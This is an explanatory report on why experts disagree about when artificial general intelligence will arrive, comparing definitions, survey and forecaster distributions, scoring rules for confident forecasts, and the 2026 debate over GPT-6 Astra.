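# Expert disagreement about near-term AGI, and how to plan when confident experts may be wrong

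## What AGI means, and when a forecast counts as wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Experts disagree widely about when it will arrive, and some are very sure of their answer. A planner in a ministry or company may hear one expert say "within three years" and another "not for decades", and has to commit money and staff before events show who was right.

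Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The dates are almost twenty years apart, but Amodei was describing how intelligent a system would be and Erdil how much work it would take over, and neither claims to know the year. Before judging between them, a planner has to know what outcome would show each forecast to be wrong.

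### Three working definitions

The widest definition in common use comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers questions including when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks such as wiring a house as well as desk work such as writing a contract. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

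Small changes in a question's wording can change the forecasts greatly. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents in the same survey when it would be feasible for machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. The gap may be purely a framing effect. It may also matter that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupation question followed several questions about particular jobs. Quoting only 2047 as "what AI researchers think" leaves out the much later forecast from the same survey.

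The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025. Panelists forecast when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, so a LEAP date is partly a prediction about other panelists' opinions. A footnote in the same post gives a higher threshold, better than *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

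Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and update forecasts, uses a checklist. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a rival site, gives it in full. One unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
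- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has the 90% average but not the 75% floor, so the criteria seem to have changed while the title stayed the same. Metaculus changed the title of a related question instead. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* had an easier list of requirements, including a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, and later became *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

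*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder Metaculus checklist is both too strict and too loose. The checklist includes robotics, which lags behind, and omits long projects and original scientific insight. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail because it couldn't do the robotics tasks. Another could pass every item but be unable to hold down a remote job. LEAP's definition would count the first system as AGI, and HLMI would count neither.

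### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even under a single definition, "when AGI arrives" can mean any of three dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes between them. The first is when the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when it is deployed in widely used products. The third is when transformation begins, with measurable changes in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states.

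Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Experts also disagree about how long transformation takes to follow capability. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first used electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help speed up its own adoption.

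The date a planner needs depends on the decision. Someone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it goes on general sale. Someone designing a retraining scheme can watch the labour market. Ord plans around transformation, using thresholds such as AI doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable.

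### Whether AGI has already arrived

By 2026 some people held that AI had already crossed the AGI threshold. Ord mentions a February piece in *Nature* that argued this about the frontier systems of the time; he would set the bar somewhat higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. The claim reached a wide public on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

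Their best evidence was GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports a score of 99.9% when the model ran in software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% in the neutral software that the foundation uses to compare companies. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the neutral software, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra also needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. The foundation called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its puzzles have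 fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus also called the model, Astra, "pretty impressive" and wrote that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI, because he had helped to write a definition and then argued from ten requirements in a bet of his, several of which look closer to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). The complaint has some force, since a forecast can never fail if sceptics may raise their standard after each result, or if enthusiasts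 may announce success without setting one.

Some of the people involved would rather drop the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh agreed with that description but thought the term mattered to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Politics has made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) notes that the legal definition in force stayed the same. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, and that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, replied that no car could yet drive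 itself in all conditions.

The working definitions make these exchanges easier to judge. LeCun's reply is evidence that AI hasn't reached HLMI, which includes driving, and robots' clumsiness is evidence that it can't yet assemble the model Ferrari in Metaculus's conditions. Neither objection applies to LEAP's definition, which excludes physical work. To show that a system meets it, Brockman or Huang would have to compare the system with good professionals in each occupation, and neither offered that comparison. Metaculus can resolve its question on a developer's credible statement, but only a statement that the system meets the listed conditions. Astra is strong evidence of fast progress, but no one has shown that it meets any of the three definitions.

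### A timeline is a distribution

People who have thought about when AGI will arrive usually have a range of dates in mind. A *timeline* is a probability distribution that divides 100% of a person's belief among possible dates, usually with some left for "never". Its mode is the most likely year. Its median is the year by which the person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of arrival before its first date and a 10% chance of arrival after its last.

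A single year can be a poor summary of a forecast. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval starts in 2027 and ends after 2050. He puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on anything later. Most listeners take a named year to mean that year give or take one, and when it passes without such AI, they conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Ord expects some of this reaction in 2027, because so many media outlets presented *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was an illustrative scenario.

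Giving a forecast as a single year also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. One person might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and it supports both statements.

Published medians can also be conditional. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 and, if it does, a middle date of 2050. Half of that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (only roughly, because medians across many people do not combine exactly). That expert would consider AGI more likely than not only some years later. For planning, the probability of AGI by a stated year is usually more useful than a single predicted year.

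### What different experts know

Company leaders see the next generation of systems before outsiders do. 80,000 Hours judges that these leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. They also chose this work because they believed in it, and they need to raise money.

Published AI researchers are a broader group with a weaker financial motive, and they understand the technology. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that speed AI up or hold it back. It is also doubtful that the respondents held their views firmly, since their answers varied with how the question was asked. Those asked to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied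 34 years.

Economists know how slowly workplaces have adopted earlier technologies. The typical risk in their forecasts is that AI won't follow the same pattern, either because software spreads faster than electric motors did or because AI itself helps workplaces adopt it.

Forecasters are practiced at turning evidence into probabilities. Superforecasters are selected for their measured accuracy, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, and many of them know little about AI. Metaculus forecasters know more about AI, but most appear to have an unusual interest in the subject. Sarma and colleagues add that prediction-market traders with a stake in AI companies may have reasons to push the price.

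None of these biases shows that a forecast is false. A chief executive with shares to sell can still be right about 2028. Nobody in any group has a track record of forecasting AGI.

### Wrong, and confidently wrong

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, and another gives 2%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the first forecast isn't refuted, because it gave that outcome an 80% chance. The second forecaster does slightly better, having given it 98%, so a planner who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the second by about 55 to 45. If AGI does arrive by then, the planner should favour the first by about 91 to 9, because the first forecaster gave the arrival ten times the probability that the second did. An arrival would therefore be much stronger evidence about which forecaster to trust than a non-arrival.

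A forecaster is *confidently wrong* if they gave a probability near 0 to something that happened, or near 1 to something that didn't. One outcome is enough to show this. But it takes many forecasts to judge whether someone is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. AGI will arrive at most once, so the evidence on calibration has to come from forecasters' records on other questions.

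The standard measure of a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better.

| Chance given to AGI by the date | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.0625 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.563 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.960 |

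The 2% forecaster gains 0.062 over the 25% forecaster if AGI stays away and loses 0.398 if it comes. Which of them does better on average depends on the true chance, *q*, which one can think of as the share of cases with the same evidence in which the event would follow. For a stated probability *p*, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster whose number is closer to *q* scores better on average. Between forecasts of 2% and 25%, the 2% forecaster does better on average only if the true chance is below the midpoint, 13.5%. She doesn't have to be exactly right, but she does need good grounds for thinking the chance is that small.

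The Brier score penalizes overconfidence in early arrival just as heavily. A forecaster who gives 98% does better on average than one who gives 75% only if the true chance is above 86.5%, and scores 0.960 if the date passes without AGI. The score changes little between extreme forecasts, however. Giving 0.1% to an event that happens scores 0.998, hardly worse than 0.960, even though the odds are about twenty times as long. Some scorers therefore prefer a logarithmic rule, whose penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

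Amodei's two statements would score differently under this test. He said 2026 or 2027 was "most likely". Read as 60%, that forecast gets a penalty of 0.36 if no AI of the kind he describes has appeared when 2028 begins. But in February 2025 he also wrote that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Read as 95%, that forecast gets a penalty of 0.90 if 2031 begins without such AI, and he would be confidently wrong. Erdil's median of 2045 leaves him much less open to being confidently wrong. If machines take over remote work in 2030, his error will be the amount by which his probability for 2030 was too low, but we can't work out that probability from a median alone.

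## How far predictions for the next ten years diverge

Someone planning for 2031 or 2036 needs to know how likely AGI is by then, but few forecasters give that probability. Most publish a median, or the years by which they put the chance of AGI at 25%, 50% and 75%. Rough estimates made by interpolating between such points in the best-known distributions range from under 20% to about 60% for the end of 2031, and from under 20% to 76% for the end of 2036. Some company leaders and some sceptics fall outside these ranges, though they rarely publish a distribution.

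### The main forecasts side by side

The largest samples come from AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reports a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110 from the same pooled forecast. AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. By then the median date for HLMI had moved up to 2042, according to the Hungarian business press article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

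Among individuals, Ord, Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander have published whole probability distributions for when AGI will arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Who and when | What has to arrive | Median | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | Source |
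|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI: every task, physical ones included | 2047 | 20% | ~29% | Grace and colleagues; Adamczewski |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | under 50% | under 50% | Portfolio |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | under 20% | under 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
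| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 | under 40% | under 40% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus, nearly 2,000 forecasts, February 2026 | Four-part checklist with robotics | 2033 | ~38% | over 50% | 80,000 Hours |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 50–63% | 76% | Forethought |
| Scott Alexander, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | ~39% | ~55% | Astral Codex Ten |
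| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that transforms the world | 2038 | ~20% | ~41% | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, undated | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | under 50% | under 50% | Forethought |
| Dario Amodei, February 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | none given; possibly 2026 or 2027 | "almost certainly" | "almost certainly" | Forethought |

Most figures marked ~ come from a straight line between two published points, so they could be off by several percentage points. Ord's 20% is his own "1 in 5" for the next five years. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term adds up to 63% by January 2033, and his median of 2030 implies a 50% probability before the end of 2031.

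The rows describe different events, so part of the spread isn't disagreement. HLMI includes wiring houses, while Alexander's threshold leaves out all manual jobs and a tenth of office jobs. But harder definitions don't always go with later dates. The Metaculus forecasters' median is 2033 for a system that can also assemble a model car. The median for LEAP's experts is more than twenty years later, even though their definition includes no robotics. LEAP's definition is stricter in requiring the system to beat very good professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not two decades of it.

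Company leaders mostly give brief predictions with a date. In January 2025 Sam Altman thought that AGI would "probably" come during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years, possibly nearer five, or until roughly 2030 to 2035. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, with a probability of "~100%". 80,000 Hours summarises the leaders as expecting AGI in two to five years. That summary fits Altman and Amodei better than Hassabis, whose range starts after Trump's term ends.

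### Reading LEAP's figures

The LEAP panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. When it began in 2025, policy researchers were the biggest group of experts (119), followed by computer scientists and people in the AI industry (76 each) and economists (68). Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The organisers ask the panel new questions every month and plan to continue until 2028, so they will be able to score many of its shorter-term forecasts.

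In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in two steps. Panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen, supposing that it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first part. For the second, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the chance of AGI by 2039, a reader has to multiply the two:

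$$P(\text{by 2039}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2039} \mid \text{before 2100}) \approx 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20.$$

The same calculation gives 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the published figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The institute's heading for this result gives a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050 but omits the condition, which makes the typical expert sound about seven years more optimistic than the figures imply.

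These products are approximate because the panelist with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists give 50%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100 and, in the same order, 25%, 10% and 60% for its arrival by 2039 if it comes this century. The medians are 80% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 20%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 12.5%, 8% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%. If the first and third panelists swapped their answers to the second part, the results would be 30%, 8% and 24%, with a median of 24%. Calculating the exact figure requires each panelist's pair of answers.

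The institute misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question. In mid-2025 it gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute then reported the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress, when it was the share of the panel they expected to choose that scenario.

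Readers on a public forum found two mistakes in this. A scenario can be the closest of three without having come true. And a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win the election. Similarly, one panelist might have answered 23% because he was sure that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which would leave it no chance of a majority. Another might have given the same answer because he saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would.

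In November 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't tell readers how probable experts think that scenario is, because the institute never asked them. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted that he or she had also misread the question. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because forecasters give the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But the date would still be later if the panel were slow to agree.

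### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its questions, so large differences between the groups' answers probably come from the questions rather than the people.

The best-known difference in the 2023 survey is between its forecasts of 2047 for AI that can do all tasks (HLMI) and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Answers about the next ten years differed too. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10%, according to the raw data in Adamczewski. For the automation of all occupations, it was 0%. The gap between the two forecast dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round, which put the automation of all occupations at 2098.

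The gap between respondents who named a year and those who gave a probability also appears in the near term. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10% likely gave a median answer of five, or 2028. Those who were asked how likely HLMI was within ten years gave a median answer of 10%, which puts the same probability in 2033. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years to human level.

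Some of the survey's answers are inconsistent. 80,000 Hours notes that the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. That is half the median chance of HLMI by the same year, even though machines that could do every task better than people could also do an AI researcher's tasks. The question about AI researchers was in the occupation version of the survey, so the inconsistency is probably due to the same framing effect, and individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves.

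Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one curve, and the choice of method can move the date by decades. Adamczewski merged the task and occupation questions and used the median respondent instead of the average probability. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Under the original method, the chance of HLMI has passed 50% by 2048. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, so his dates are best treated as an alternative to the originals.

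A planner could use the 2023 survey's pooled answer about tasks, which gives 20% by 2031, or the average answer to its direct question about all occupations within ten years, which gives about 6% by 2033. Adamczewski found that other writers had quoted the task results far more often, so the public has mostly heard the earlier dates.

### Spread within each group

Expert groups look more united than they are when only their medians are reported. In the 2023 survey, estimates of the chance of HLMI within ten years ranged from 0% at the 15th percentile to 50% at the 85th. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

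Forecasters with good records on political questions also disagree with one another about AGI. 80,000 Hours compares two groups that used the Metaculus definition. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's members have a stronger interest in AI.

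LEAP's experts were as divided over the narrower question of whether AI would, by 2040, substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. When asked in 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Profession explained little of this disagreement. The institute compared how LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers answered its early questions, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the common view that engineers are optimistic and economists are sceptical.

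Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did find a divide when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Both findings may be right, because the interviews concerned what happens once AI automates AI research, not the date of AGI, and because LEAP has few members from the leading companies. Twenty-five people are also too few to establish how large the divide is.

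### Medians that moved both ways

AI researchers' forecasts moved sharply after 2022. The median date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The median for all occupations moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, then earlier, to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 individual tasks and later for the other 11.

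The 2024 figure also has limits. The answers are two years old, and about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner, as their employers do, a fuller sample would have produced an earlier median.

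Metaculus moved in the opposite direction. In 2020, its median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median had fallen to 2031, but 80,000 Hours found it at 2033 in February 2026. The date by which forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance had also moved two years later, to 2029. Since only one year had passed, the median forecast put AGI a year further away than before.

The predictions of some prominent individuals, such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, have moved closer together, though they still differ. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Forethought reports that his distribution has moved later since 2023, while Erdil's has moved earlier.

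Superforecasters' predictions have moved much closer to the experts'. The 33 who answered in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, whereas LEAP's superforecasters gave it roughly 40% by 2047, using a definition that doesn't include robotics. They now expect AGI slightly sooner than LEAP's experts do, and the gap is larger for one measure of progress towards it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that it can complete with 80% success. The median expert expects this to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

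LEAP has also repeated one of its first questions, about how important AI will be by 2040 compared with past technologies. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that over nine months the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

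All the forecasts in the table with a stated date were made before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

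Two thirds of these researchers thought that AGI was already here or would arrive by late 2031. Each person chose one period and could have been very unsure of it, so this share isn't a 66% probability. The poll is small, and its definition of AGI is looser than HLMI or LEAP's because it doesn't require AI to beat professionals in every occupation. It is weak evidence that researchers now expect AGI sooner than when the larger surveys were done, but it is the only evidence here from after Astra's release.

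### What remains when the definitions match

If everyone were forecasting a system able to do nearly all office work, whether or not anyone had deployed it, many of the distributions in the table would overlap. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra forecast when remote jobs would be automated. All three curves had an early peak and a long tail, and differed mainly in how far they stretched. In a set of 2023 forecasts that Epoch AI collected, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Forethought presents both sets of curves as evidence that the forecasters themselves are unsure.

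If Kokotajlo and Ord were forecasting the same event, Kokotajlo would give it somewhat under a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2031, and Ord about 20%. If it happened by then, that would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by about three to one, and if it didn't, that would favour Ord's by about two to one. Neither outcome would show that the less accurate forecast had been unreasonable. A government that took either forecast seriously would have to prepare both for AGI within five years and for a much longer wait.

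The disagreement with people near 0% is of a different kind. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of those who stated a chance of HLMI within ten years put it at zero, as did at least half of those who answered about all occupations. Some may have typed 0 to mean "less than one percent". One participant in the online debate about LEAP put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. His definition is stricter than most because it requires a system to learn from as few examples as a human does and to be as reliable.

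Public sceptics seldom give a number. In November 2026 Yann LeCun said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, but that was a remark about the present. He has long claimed that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, cannot lead to AGI. Gary Marcus replied to Huang in September by asking for a definition and evidence, and did not offer a date of his own. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. A weak product launch is some evidence of slower progress, but it can't rule out AGI over the following decade.

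Even if LeCun is right about language models, AGI could come within ten years, because researchers might find another method. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought that it already existed or was at most five years away, so at least 18% must have held both views. A sceptic who relies on LeCun's claim to put the probability of AGI within ten years near zero also has to argue that no breakthrough will come in time.

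Fewer researchers seem to be nearly certain that AGI is close than nearly certain that it isn't. In 2023, at most about 15% of those who gave a probability of HLMI within ten years put it above 50%. Adamczewski found that forecasts for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 split into two large camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%, but he found no such split in the HLMI forecasts for any year. Company leaders such as Amodei and Musk have made the strongest claims that AGI will arrive soon.

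The two most extreme forecasts conflict under any definition of AGI. Musk was practically sure that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, while the other forecast put the chance of AGI by 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. By the start of 2033, at least one of these confident forecasts will have proved badly wrong.

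## Why informed people disagree

Experts whose AGI forecasts differ by decades mostly read the same papers and see the same test results. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Much of the difference comes from four cruxes, which are questions whose answers would move one side towards the other. They are whether present methods can produce AGI, how much test scores show about progress towards it, whether AI will speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, and how quickly a capable system would change the economy. Someone can be optimistic about one of these and sceptical about the next, so two people with the same forecast may disagree on most of these questions.

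### Are present methods enough?

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Both steps tend to work better with more computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse reports an estimate, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 was about as large. People who expect AGI soon think another increase of that size would probably be enough to reach it.

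Recent results favour the experts who expect AGI soon. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year to the end of 2025. Progress was faster in 2026 on some tests, such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both ran in the same neutral software. OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, the company was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

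The same opinion piece gives a sceptical reading of these successes. AI does best where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding and mathematics, and worse where results are slow or messy, as in curing cancer. Reinforcement learning depends on fast, clear feedback, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress on work that nobody can assess for months.

Sceptics also name abilities that present systems lack, such as continual learning. A new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and picking up how the office works, whereas a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. The model can keep notes and reread them, but that may not make it much better at the job. Optimists answer that long notes and frequent retraining could be good enough.

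Another is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that a system uses to predict the effects of its actions. LeCun argues that a system can't learn a good one by predicting text. The state of robotics supports his view, since Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that AI could answer PhD-level science questions while no robot could reliably assemble furniture. But ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broadest version of his claim, because a player has to work out each puzzle's rules by acting and watching what happens. These puzzles are still far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

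An employer could test continual learning by giving an AI system and a new recruit the same job for six months, without retraining the system, and comparing how quickly their error rates fell. Sceptics would lose one of their best arguments if the system kept pace. If scores on hard new tests stopped rising while companies kept adding computing power, optimists would lose theirs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies probably can't sustain the present rate of growth beyond 2030, since a $1 trillion computing cluster is close to the most the US economy could support. Many people therefore think that AGI will come either before 2030 or much later.

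### What do benchmarks and time horizons measure?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil can expect similar benchmark scores and still forecast AGI many years apart. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to how they interpret the scores. Erdil trusts the scores less than Lifland does as a guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do, so he thinks more progress will still be needed once AI scores highly.

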